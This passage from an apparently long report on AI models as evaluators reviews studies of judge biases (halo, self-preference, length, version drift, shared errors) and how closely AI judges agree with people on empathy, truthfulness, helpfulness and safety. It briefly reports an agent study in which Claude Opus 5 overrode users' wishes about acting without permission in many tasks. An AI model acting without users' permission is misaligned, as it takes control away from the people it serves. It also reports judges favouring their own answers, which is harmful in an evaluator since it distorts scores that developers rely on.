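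Scoring each skill in a separate call reduced the effect. When six cheaper judges marked 125 essays again this way, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges.

It is still unclear whether AI judges show more halo than people. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the AI judges' halo was 0.26 and the trained raters' averaged 0.15, but the AI figure came from the Brazilian essays and the human figure from English ones, with different skills. When the AI judges then marked the same English essays on the same skills as the people, the result reversed. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59.

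The human raters' figures had also risen, from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36, although their marks were the same and the only change was the addition of the AI judges to the statistical model. Halo figures from different studies therefore can't be compared. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because the second comparison was not planned in advance.

Separate prompts may not remove halo entirely. Oh and colleagues gave their judges one prompt for the quality of the agent's work and another for the user's trust, but the two scores still correlated at 0.70. The quality score correlated at only 0.34 with how often the agent respected the user's wishes about acting without permission. Claude Opus 5 respected those wishes in 52.4% of tasks, yet the judges gave it 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.7 for being understandable, two of the five parts of the trust score.

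People trust competent assistants more, so some link between competence and trust is reasonable. But people were much less forgiving when Oh and colleagues showed 30 participants logs of an agent that did its work correctly. The participants' trust fell by an average of 1.9 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overriding them.

The order of questions in a prompt can also change the scores. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed their ten questions so that the question about genocide came first, and most models then gave lower hatefulness scores. The change was statistically significant for four models, which were the four least capable on a general index. For GPT-OSS 120B, the most affected model, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. Asking each question in its own call avoids the problem and left the models'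 severity largely unchanged.

### Self-preference

Some judges favour their own answers or those of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own phrasing is highly predictable to it, which may lead it to give a higher score. The paper also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to them.

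Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better, and because judges differ in severity. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 study of answers to medical questions, illustrates both problems. A GPT model called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale than other judges did, because it scored all answers severely. It still ranked its own answer above 93.7% of competing answers, which was partly justified, since Terra came second overall. The fairest measure in the paper compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give it. On this measure every judge favoured itself, and the two GPT judges did so most.

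*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, however, found that apparent self-preference disappeared after it controlled for other differences between texts. Before any controls, Kimi K2.6 scored its own texts 1.09 points higher than those of other models, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test:

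self-preference = chance that a judge favours its own inferior answer − chance that it favours a similarly inferior answer from another model

Suppose a judge wrongly prefers its own answer on 40% of hard questions and wrongly prefers a comparable model's answer on 35% of them. Then only 5 of the 40 percentage points come from self-preference, and the other 35 come from the difficulty of the questions.

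The simplest precaution is to ignore the scores a model gives itself. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions, then score their own and one another's answers from 1 to 10. Most rated their own answers higher than the other models did. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy can be checked, the scores models received from others had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves.

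When each value has its own judge, self-preference can distort only one value's score. If the phone company's assistant and its empathy judge come from the same model family, only the empathy score may be too high. The assistant would then look more empathetic than truthful because of the choice of judge rather than the quality of its replies.

### Length and other priorities

A judge may prefer a longer answer because it looks more thorough, even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues reported this bias in 2023, as *Who Judges Matters* notes, but how strong it is in current judges is less clear than it is for self-preference. A reward model can also learn a preference for length from its training data, depending on the dataset. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferred answers tended to be wordier in the Nectar dataset but less wordy in PPE Best-of-K.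 Two helpfulness judges trained on these different labels could therefore disagree about whether the phone company's short reply should have been longer.

Judges differ in which qualities they consider important, and length is one example. Cao and colleagues had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then separately on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and empathy. They left two models out of the main analysis because their attribute verdicts often changed with the order of the answers. When two of the remaining 19 preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, the models split 8 to 11 overall, even though all 19 found answer B more specific and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight found answer A more insightful.

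To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to each judge's choices:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(constant + sum of weight × verdict over all attributes))

A verdict here is a judge's decision about which answer has more of an attribute, and the weight is how strongly that attribute influences the judge's overall choice. The weights were stable for each judge, but their average correlation between judges was only 0.61. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

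This matters more for a judge that scores helpfulness, which can include almost anything a user wants, than for one with a narrow question. If the phone company used Gemma 3 to judge helpfulness, a kind tone could raise both the helpfulness and empathy scores, so the composite score would count it twice.

Judges also disagree about facts more than their high average agreement suggests. When judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons but on factual accuracy in only 64.2%, where chance would give about 50%. Some of this disagreement is expected, because judges that disagree about facts have a good reason to prefer different answers, but two truthfulness judges still can't be treated as interchangeable.

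### Changes between model versions

When a provider updates a model, the judge changes too. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
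| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were too large to be due to chance. A developer couldn't have predicted their direction, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much more severe with the next. A drop of 133 points equals about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. If the phone company's empathy judge changed this much overnight, the assistant would seem to have become colder even though it hadn't changed.

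Weighted kappa, which measures agreement with people, also changed clearly in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected updates to change severity and leave agreement about the same. A developer who tracked kappa might have noticed that something had happened, but couldn't have told from it whether the scores went up or down.

All the judges ran on one hosted platform, so it is unclear whether the changes came from the models themselves or from the way the provider ran them. A provider can also withdraw a judge. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study, so only 11 judges marked the English essays. A developer with three judges from three providers has three update schedules to follow, and an update to any one judge can change the gap between the scores for two values.

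### When rankings survive

When the same judges score every system, differences in severity often have little effect on the ranking. Qwen and Gemini gave the agents' work very different average scores, but when Oh and colleagues ranked the 23 agents by their average score from each judge, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.999. This figure somewhat overstates the judges' agreement, because the work quality score includes rule-based checks that do not depend on the judge. The trust score has no such checks, and its rank correlation was still 0.97. Litvak and Liu's two judges also differed in strictness, but they ranked the four versions of the prompt in the same order on invented facts, harmful advice and sycophancy.

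To test this effect, Margalit and colleagues rescaled the scores from each of their 12 judges to the same mean and spread, then ranked the models again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one, and no model moved more than two places. The method of combining the scores affected the ranking more. When they turned the same scores into wins and losses and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess, the correlation with the original ranking was only 0.76.

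A stable ranking can still be wrong. One of the researchers rated 540 of the answers by hand, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the AI judges' average scores.

### Shared errors

Different judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their judges the same criteria for scoring nine sets of human-rated texts. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters. For HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between Jev and the three language models but 0.31 between these judges and the human labels.

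Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the 12 errors in each of the seven sets about which Jev was most confident. The three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3% if the errors were independent, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer in similar cases. For Decider, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

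Some of these errors may be defensible readings. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed with one another. But the judges also made the same errors on cases where the raters all agreed. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest possible causes, including similar training data, overly literal readings of the criteria, and conventions that the human raters knew but the rubric left out. In their tests, the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

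How likely AI judges are to struggle with the same answers also depends on the value they are scoring. Cong and colleagues measured how far ratings of news summaries strayed from what their Rasch models predicted, separately for 17 AI judges and for human raters. They called a case hard for a group if the deviation was above that group's median. Consistency (whether a summary is faithful to its source) was hard in 74.7% of cases for the AI judges and 50.8% for people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. Consistency is the closest of the four rated qualities to truthfulness, so extra human checks would probably be more useful for truthfulness than for how well a text reads.

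### What separate judges gain and cost

In the essay study, separate calls to one model were enough to halve the halo effect. Using different models as well adds differences in how harshly the judges score. On the Brazilian essays, two judges picked at random would differ by 75 points on average, equivalent to about 0.3 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

Separate judges also do not provide independent evidence about the same reply. Fluency and confidence could earn an answer high scores from the empathy, truthfulness and helpfulness judges at once. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges on the same criteria, so their figures don't show how often this happens when each judge scores a different value. Until a developer has checked for this, three high scores for the phone company's reply shouldn't count as three separate confirmations that the reply is good.

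## How closely do AI judges agree with people on each value?

AI judges often make the same mistakes as each other, so developers need to check them against people. Two large studies did this for empathy, and their results at first seem to conflict. One found that an AI judge agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The other found that AI judges scored replies far more generously than experts did.

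### Empathy in 21 narrow questions

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to be supportive. Fifty conversations come from each of four datasets: chats between online workers, replies on Reddit's mental health forums, written replies to a stranger's recorded story, and practice chats about trouble at work. Each dataset has its own questions, 21 across all four, and its own scale of three, five or seven points.

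Two senior communication professors and a junior scholar, all co-authors of the study, rated every conversation. So did three language models, and online workers (the crowd) supplied another set of ratings. The main results use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the weighted kappas for seven of the questions:

| What the question asks about | Between experts (median pair) | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
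|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Showing an understanding of the person's feelings, as one overall rating | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
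| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

On a typical question, Gemini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Each kappa comes from only 50 conversations, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.60 is too small to matter. The crowd's median kappa was much lower, at 0.33, although the crowd beat Gemini on three questions, including the one about warmth. The preprint's discussion gives the crowd's median as 0.20, but its results section gives 0.33, which matches the 21 values in its table.

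The comparison favoured Gemini in two ways. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert, but they compared Gemini with the median of all three, which varies less than a single expert's score. They also gave Gemini a guide to supportive listening and three example conversations with expert scores, while most of the crowd workers had little or no training. The workers who rated the Reddit replies had up to an hour of training and still fell short of the experts.

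However, the experts could probably have agreed more closely with each other. Communication researchers normally train raters together until they reach a set level of agreement, but these three had only the questions to work from. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the experts' figures as a lower bound.

Agreement also varies by model. A supplementary table comparing all three models with the experts gives lower medians of 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring raised the median to 0.57 for Claude and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but lowered it to 0.48 for Gemini.

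Agreement was highest for acts that are explicit in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. It was lower where raters had to judge whether a reply conveyed real understanding. Gemini tended to agree less with the experts on questions where the experts agreed less with each other. Across the 21 questions, its kappas with the experts had a correlation of 0.67 with the kappas between experts. For the crowd, the correlation was 0.17.

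Dismissing emotions is the main exception. No model had a kappa above 0.17 on this question with either style of prompt, while the three pairs of experts had kappas of 0.35, 0.49 and 0.51. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all replies get the same rating, but this can't fully explain the models' low kappas, because the experts rated the same conversations.

This weakness is a problem for an empathy judge. Suppose the phone company's assistant had told the bereaved customer that everybody hates making these calls. One supporter in the study wrote something similar ("we all wish things were different"), and the experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's distress as something everyone feels. Four crowdworkers each described the same reply differently, as validating, encouraging the person to say more, showing understanding, or dismissive.

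Gemini's kappa on the overall rating, which is very similar to the single empathy score a developer might ask for, was 0.35, well below its median. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), AI models judge empathy almost as well as experts. That is a fair summary of the results on the typical narrow question, but it is too generous for the overall rating.

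### Empathy as one overall rating

Badawi and colleagues, whose ratings produced the false gap between empathy and informativeness, collected overall ratings in a larger study. They took 1,000 one-turn conversations from counselling datasets. Each conversation had ten replies, nine from language models and one written by a person. Three people with psychiatric training and four AI judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, giving 70,000 ratings per judge.

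To measure agreement, they first averaged the scores for each source of replies (a model or the human writers) over all the conversations. They left out each judge's scores for its own replies, so every ICC compares two sets of nine averages. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest of the four AI judges:

| Quality | ICC for consistency | ICC for absolute agreement | AI score minus expert score (points) | Remaining error on a single reply (points) |
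|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 1.01 |
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.93 to 1.06 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.80 to 1.04 |
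| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.64 to 0.71 |

For empathy, the judges ranked the sources in nearly the same order as the experts but gave them much higher scores. GPT-4o inflated its scores by 0.82 points, almost as much as the gap between the highest and lowest of the experts' averages for the nine language models (4.60 and 3.62). For informativeness, the judges were about as consistent with the experts but inflated scores much less, so every judge had far better absolute agreement.

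The consistency figures for empathy are uncertain because they are based on only nine averages. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 0.33 to 0.89 for GPT-4o. The human-written replies may account for some of this uncertainty. The published averages imply that the experts gave these replies about 2.8 for empathy, well below the weakest model's score. A judge that also scores the human-written replies lower gets much of its consistency from that difference alone, but may still be poor at ranking the language models against each other.

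Badawi and colleagues also label the reliability of each result as good, moderate or poor. These labels are easy to misread because they depend on the width of the confidence interval rather than the level of agreement. GPT-4o's scores for guidance are labelled "good" even though they are 0.77 points too high.

### Errors on single replies

The last column of the table shows how far a judge typically is from the experts on one reply after a correction for its average inflation. It comes from the mean squared errors that Badawi and colleagues report:

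remaining error = √(mean squared error − inflation²)

For GPT-4o on empathy, this is √(1.391 − 0.817²), or 0.85 points. If GPT-4o scores a reply 4 for empathy, the best guess at the experts' score is about 3.2, give or take 0.85.

By this measure, the judges are no worse at scoring empathy than informativeness. Their scores for the two qualities differ mostly in severity. Badawi and colleagues think calibration could correct the scores for informativeness and guidance, but they recommend stricter human oversight for empathy. The errors on single replies give little support for treating the qualities so differently, though the wide confidence intervals for empathy still call for caution.

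Some of the remaining error may come from the experts. They spent 5 to 10 minutes on a conversation with ten replies, or 30 to 60 seconds to read each reply and rate it on seven qualities. Different experts would probably not have given exactly the same scores.

Safety has the smallest errors on single replies but the lowest consistency, because an ICC depends on how much the answers differ, and they hardly differed on safety. The experts' averages for the language models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.32 to 4.76 for informativeness. The judges' scores clustered even closer to the top. Claude had the lowest average of the four judges, 4.85, and a consistency of 0.69, while o4-mini averaged 4.97 and had a consistency of 0.26.

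Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges lack the expertise to rate safety and relevance. For safety, the lack of spread in the scores is at least as likely an explanation. Either way, a developer can't rely on these judges to rank systems on safety.

### How both results can hold

Kumar and colleagues compared ratings of single conversations, while Badawi and colleagues compared averages over 1,000 conversations, in which random errors largely cancel out. If the errors are independent, a random error of 0.9 points on a single reply shrinks to about 0.03 points in such an average (0.9 divided by the square root of 1,000). A constant inflation of 0.8 points doesn't shrink. We'd expect high consistency and poor absolute agreement from a judge that is lenient and fairly noisy but responds to the right differences.

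The two studies also use different statistics. Gemini's weighted kappa of 0.60 is most comparable to the ICC for absolute agreement, because a judge's leniency lowers both. The judges in the second study still did worse by that measure, with ICCs of 0.29 to 0.50 for empathy.

The choice of replies may explain much of this difference. Kumar and colleagues used only supportive replies written by people, and for three of the four datasets they deliberately included some that the crowd had rated best and worst. Obvious differences between replies make agreement easier. The second study used mostly replies from language models, which the experts generally rated highly, so the replies differed less and the same amount of leniency mattered more. A developer scoring an AI assistant has replies like those in the second study, and Kumar and colleagues did not test their judges on AI replies.

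The people and the instructions also differed. Communication scholars may look for different things than people trained in psychiatry, and Gemini may have learned how strict to be from its three examples with expert scores. Still, the first study shows signs of leniency. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and the AI ratings typically fell between the two.

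Both studies used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and GPT-4o did worse in each. It had the lowest median kappa in the first study, and the highest inflation and lowest absolute agreement for empathy in the second. This makes it less likely that the differences between judges are due to the quirks of one dataset.

### Truthfulness

A truthfulness judge can be given a list of correct answers, which an empathy judge never has. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark answers to questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. For each question, the judge received the answer to be marked, the correct answer and a typical wrong answer, and had to return "correct" or "incorrect".

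Two of the researchers marked 235 of the answers by the same rules. They agreed with each other on 95.7% of the answers, and GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. The corresponding kappas were 0.92 between the two people, and 0.81 and 0.73 between GPT-4o and each of them. With only two possible verdicts, there are no larger and smaller disagreements to weight, so this is the ordinary form of kappa:

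kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 47%. For the first researcher, that gives (0.902 − 0.473) / (1 − 0.473), or 0.81.

These kappas are higher than Gemini's typical 0.60 for empathy, but GPT-4o fell further short of the level of agreement between people. Gemini agreed with the experts on empathy as well as they agreed with each other. Here the two researchers agreed with each other almost perfectly, while GPT-4o disagreed with one of them on roughly one answer in ten and with the other on roughly one in seven.

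High agreement also doesn't show that the marking rules are good, because the people followed the same rules as the judge. An answer counts as correct if any part of it matches the correct answer, and as incorrect only if it matches the wrong answer or directly contradicts the correct one. Suppose the key for the bereaved customer's question said that there is no fee. The phone company's reply would count as correct because it also says there is no fee, even though it falsely promises to close the account within two days. GPT-4o and a human marker could agree on this verdict and both miss the error that matters to the customer.

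Without an answer key, the judge has to rely on what the model learned in training. That may work for well-known facts, but a general-purpose model has no way to check how long this particular company takes to close an account. The kappas of 0.81 and 0.73 therefore do not apply to a judge that has neither a key nor the company's policy.

The models that Cao and colleagues tested often disagreed about factual accuracy. This suggests that accuracy is hard to judge, but it doesn't show how often an AI judge would agree with a person.

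Agreement again looks better for averages than for single answers. Margalit and colleagues found that models' average scores closely matched their accuracy on TruthfulQA. This supports using such scores to rank models on truthfulness, but it does not show that a judge can pick out the one false sentence in a reply.

Kashyap and colleagues compared their GPT-4o honesty judge with three graduate researchers in language processing on 50 answers. The judge agreed with the researchers 78.6% of the time. In one of its mistakes, it marked an answer about whether climate change is real as dishonest. The answer said that human activity contributes significantly to climate change, and the researchers considered it honest.

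### Helpfulness and safety

The same check used 50 answers for each value. Agreement was 81.2% for helpfulness, also judged by GPT-4o, and 83.4% for safety, judged by the Beaver-Dam classifier. One answer out of 50 is 2 percentage points, so the agreement rates for the three values differ by no more than two or three answers. Kashyap and colleagues warn that the small sample limits what the check can show.

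These percentages also include agreement by chance, which depends on how common each verdict is. For their new method, Kashyap and colleagues report that 61.3% of answers won their comparison, 56.0% were truthful and 22.0% were unsafe. If the judges and the people both gave verdicts at these rates, the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, would be about 0.60 for helpfulness, 0.57 for honesty and 0.52 for safety. Safety would drop from first place to last, because two raters who call most answers safe will often agree by chance. These kappas are only illustrations, since the human raters used a three-point scale, but they show why the raw percentages can't rank the values.

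"Helpfulness" also means different things in different studies. Kashyap and colleagues call an answer helpful if it is relevant and useful in response to a general instruction. Badawi and colleagues define helpfulness as the ability to reduce distress and improve the user's emotional state, which is closer to empathy. Their results for helpfulness and empathy are similar. Judges scored both too high, and absolute agreement for helpfulness ranged from 0.39 to 0.74. Their guidance score, which covers next steps and practical recommendations, is closer to what most developers mean by helpfulness. On guidance, the judges ranked the sources well but scored them up to 0.77 points too high.

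AI judges' agreement with people on single answers can be quite low for everyday assistant replies. Rao and Callison-Burch found an average weighted kappa of 0.31 between AI judges and the human labels in HelpSteer2. The judges had no answer key, and people can reasonably disagree about how much detail or explanation a helpful reply needs.

Agreement on safety depends heavily on what the judge is asked. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested their models with harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench, and asked GPT-4o only whether a reply started to comply or showed willingness to do so. On 235 replies, GPT-4o's kappas with the two researchers were 0.82 and 0.80, compared with 0.96 between the researchers. When Badawi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of mental health replies from 1 to 5, its consistency was only 0.48. Seeing whether a chatbot has begun to answer a harmful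 request is much easier than deciding how safe its advice is for a distressed person.

### The figures side by side

The table collects the main results. A dash means that the comparison has no corresponding figure for agreement between people.

| Value | Study | AI judge | Scale | People | Agreement between judge and people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Kumar and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with scored examples | 3, 5 or 7 points | Three communication experts | Median weighted kappa 0.60 | Median weighted kappa 0.58 |
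| Empathy | Badawi and colleagues | Four models | 5 points, averaged by source | Three people with psychiatric training | ICC 0.84 to 0.91 (consistency), 0.29 to 0.50 (absolute) | – |
| Truthfulness | Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o, with an answer key | Correct or incorrect | Two of the researchers | Kappa 0.81 and 0.73 | Kappa 0.92 |
| Honesty | Kashyap and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 points for the people | Three graduate researchers | 78.6% | Kappa 0.72 for all three values |
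| Helpfulness (general instructions) | Kashyap and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 points for the people | Three graduate researchers | 81.2% | Kappa 0.72 for all three values |
| Helpfulness (relief of distress) | Badawi and colleagues | Four models | 5 points, averaged by source | Three people with psychiatric training | ICC 0.73 to 0.90 (consistency), 0.39 to 0.74 (absolute) | – |
| Safety (complying with a harmful request) | Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes or no | Two of the researchers | Kappa 0.82 and 0.80 | Kappa 0.96 |
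| Safety (mental health replies) | Badawi and colleagues | Four models | 5 points, averaged by source | Three people with psychiatric training | ICC 0.26 to 0.69 (consistency), 0.12 to 0.60 (absolute) | – |

The rows of results differ in several ways unrelated to the values, so they are not enough to conclude that AI judges are best at safety or truthfulness and worst at empathy.

The answer key is one of them. With it, the judge only has to check whether two texts match, not whether a claim about the world is true. An empathy judge has no such key, although Gemini's examples with expert scores served a similar purpose.

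Agreement figures also depend on the number of points on the scale. Kumar and colleagues used F1, which measures how often two raters choose exactly the same category and accounts for both false alarms and misses. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 on the three-point questions and 32.0 on the seven-point ones. Most of this drop comes from the scale, since exact matches are rarer when there are more points to choose from.

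Merging the points on a rating scale can make the same ratings appear to agree much more closely. On a seven-point question about whether the person would feel accepted, F1 between one expert and the crowd was 16.4. When Kumar and colleagues merged the seven points into two, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on where they put the cut-off. Weighted kappa is less sensitive to this because it gives partial credit for near misses.

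Measured agreement also depends on which answers are used to test the judge. Ma and colleagues built a yes-or-no test set for helpfulness from HelpSteer2, where people had rated replies from 0 to 4. They counted a 4 as helpful and a 0 or 1 as unhelpful, and left out replies rated 2 or 3. This suited their purpose, which was to find the parts of a model that respond to helpfulness, but a judge checked only against such clear cases would seem more reliable than it is on ordinary replies.

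Measured agreement may depend most on which people the AI judge is compared with. Gemini's median kappa for empathy was 0.60 when compared with the experts. The same scores gave a median of 0.30 across 21 kappas when compared with the crowd. The experts may not always be the right reference, since the people who asked for support rated the replies more like the crowd did.

Most of these figures also come from 2024 and 2025 models. Developers can't assume that a newer judge agrees more closely with people, because updates to the essay-marking judges changed both how severely they marked and how closely their marks matched human ones.

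It is safer to compare a judge with the people in its own study, who scored the same answers on the same scale. By that standard, Gemini did well on most of the narrow empathy questions, while GPT-4o fell short of human markers on truthfulness even when it was given the correct answers. The kappas for empathy are lower partly because the experts often disagreed with one another. To interpret a judge's kappa, a developer therefore needs at least two people to score the same sample, separately for each value.

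## Does a model's empathy score measure empathy?

An AI judge can agree closely with human experts and still lack construct validity if the experts are also measuring the wrong thing. Whether an empathy score measures empathy depends on what "empathy" means, and researchers use the word for a trait, a way of writing, and a feeling in the person who receives a reply.

### Trait, wording and feeling

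Empathy as a trait is how well someone understands and shares another person's emotions. Psychologists divide it into cognitive empathy (working out what the other person feels) and affective empathy (feeling something in response). Empathic communication concerns wording, and Kumar and colleagues define it as acknowledging and responding sensitively to a person's emotions, experiences and perspectives to make them feel understood. Perceived empathy is the feeling of being understood.

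Each of these can occur without the others. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but systematically fail to express it. The same wording can also produce different feelings. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. They rated the replies as more empathic when they were labelled as human-written.

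A judge that reads a transcript can observe only the wording, not what the writer felt or intended. Kumar and colleagues warn that questions about intentions lead raters to guess. They left empathy as a personal trait out of their study of AI judges, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have it. Other researchers give models psychological tests of empathy. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tentative evidence that models do better on cognitive than on affective empathy. But a model's test result doesn't show how empathetic any one of its replies is.

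A judge can predict whether a reply will make someone feel understood, but it can't observe how the person reacts. It can find the words "I'm so sorry about your mother" in the phone company's reply, but the transcript doesn't show whether they comfort the customer or annoy her because they come from a machine. It also doesn't show how she feels on the ninth day, when the account is still open.

### What the frameworks ask

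The four frameworks that Kumar and colleagues used differ in which parts of the wording they count. The last column of the table illustrates how each one might apply to the phone company's reply, though real raters might disagree.

| Framework | Points | What raters assess | The phone company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 5 | Whether the reply shows an understanding of the person's feelings, is relevant, and is easy to understand | High for relevance and clarity, middling for understanding |
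| EPITOME | 3 | Emotional reactions (warmth or concern), explorations (asking about the person's experiences and feelings), interpretations (communicating an understanding of them) | High for emotional reactions, lowest score for explorations, low for interpretations |
| Perceived Empathy | 7 | Whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; how much emotional support, practical support and effort the reply contains | High for practical support, middling for most of the rest |
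| Lend an Ear | 5 | Three things to do (validate emotions, encourage the person to say more, paraphrase to show understanding) and three to avoid (unsolicited advice, talking about oneself, dismissing emotions) | Low on most of the things to do, but free of the faults |

The reply might get 3 points out of 6 if a developer added up its scores on the three EPITOME questions, each scored from 0 to 2. It could get full marks on the practical support question from Perceived Empathy. Suppose the assistant had instead replied, "That sounds exhausting. What has been the hardest part of this week?" This reply would do well on EPITOME and Lend an Ear, but it would get the lowest score for practical support and leave the customer without an answer about the fee.

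The frameworks can differ sharply. Practical advice counts as a form of support in Perceived Empathy, but as a fault in Lend an Ear if nobody asked for it. Nobody knows how often the four would disagree about real replies, because Kumar and colleagues applied each framework only to its own 50 conversations.

### Does the rubric cover the concept?

Content validity is the degree to which a rubric covers the whole of a concept and nothing else. The rubric in Empathetic Dialogues has poor content validity because only one of its three questions is about empathy. A cold reply that was relevant and fluent could get high scores on the other two.

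EPITOME covers more, because its emotional reactions correspond to affective empathy and its interpretations to cognitive empathy, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. But it has no question about harm, so if a reply expressed concern, asked a question, and then told the bereaved customer that everyone loses a parent eventually, nothing in the framework would directly penalise that last remark. Lend an Ear does have a question about dismissing emotions, but AI judges agreed with experts less on that question than on any other.

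Even a scoring question on the right subject may leave too much to the rater's interpretation. One supporter in the EPITOME data asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts rated this a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings because it handed the work of support back to that person or to their friends. The crowdworker gave it the highest score. Across the 50 EPITOME conversations, crowdworkers saw strong communication of understanding in half, and the experts saw it in a fifth.

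Developers also disagree about whether empathy includes warmth. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) describes a judge that scores emotional validation on five criteria, one of which is warmth and support. Under the *EthicMind* rubric, the judge must ignore tone. Warmth would therefore raise a vague reply's score only under the first rubric.

Some rubrics also give credit for holding back advice. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models from 1 to 10 on each of nine qualities of emotional support. One was advice restraint, which means not rushing to advise a user who wants to be heard. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on advice restraint, but only 0.32 points lower on the average of all nine qualities. A developer who used a rubric without advice restraint, or who looked only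 at the average, would have missed most of the change.

The drop seems to come more from GPT-5's default behaviour than from a lack of ability. When Huang and colleagues told the model to reflect and validate unless the user asked for advice, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points. Two judges from other companies measured roughly half that gain, but both found a clear improvement.

Restraint is appropriate only in some settings, however. The bereaved customer asked about a fee and wanted the account closed, so an assistant that just listened would have failed her. A developer can't assume that a rubric written for emotional support also measures empathy in customer service.

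### Do different measures agree?

If several measures all capture empathy, they should broadly agree, which is the standard of convergence. Kumar and colleagues checked how much the questions within each framework overlapped in the experts' ratings. They used the variance inflation factor:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

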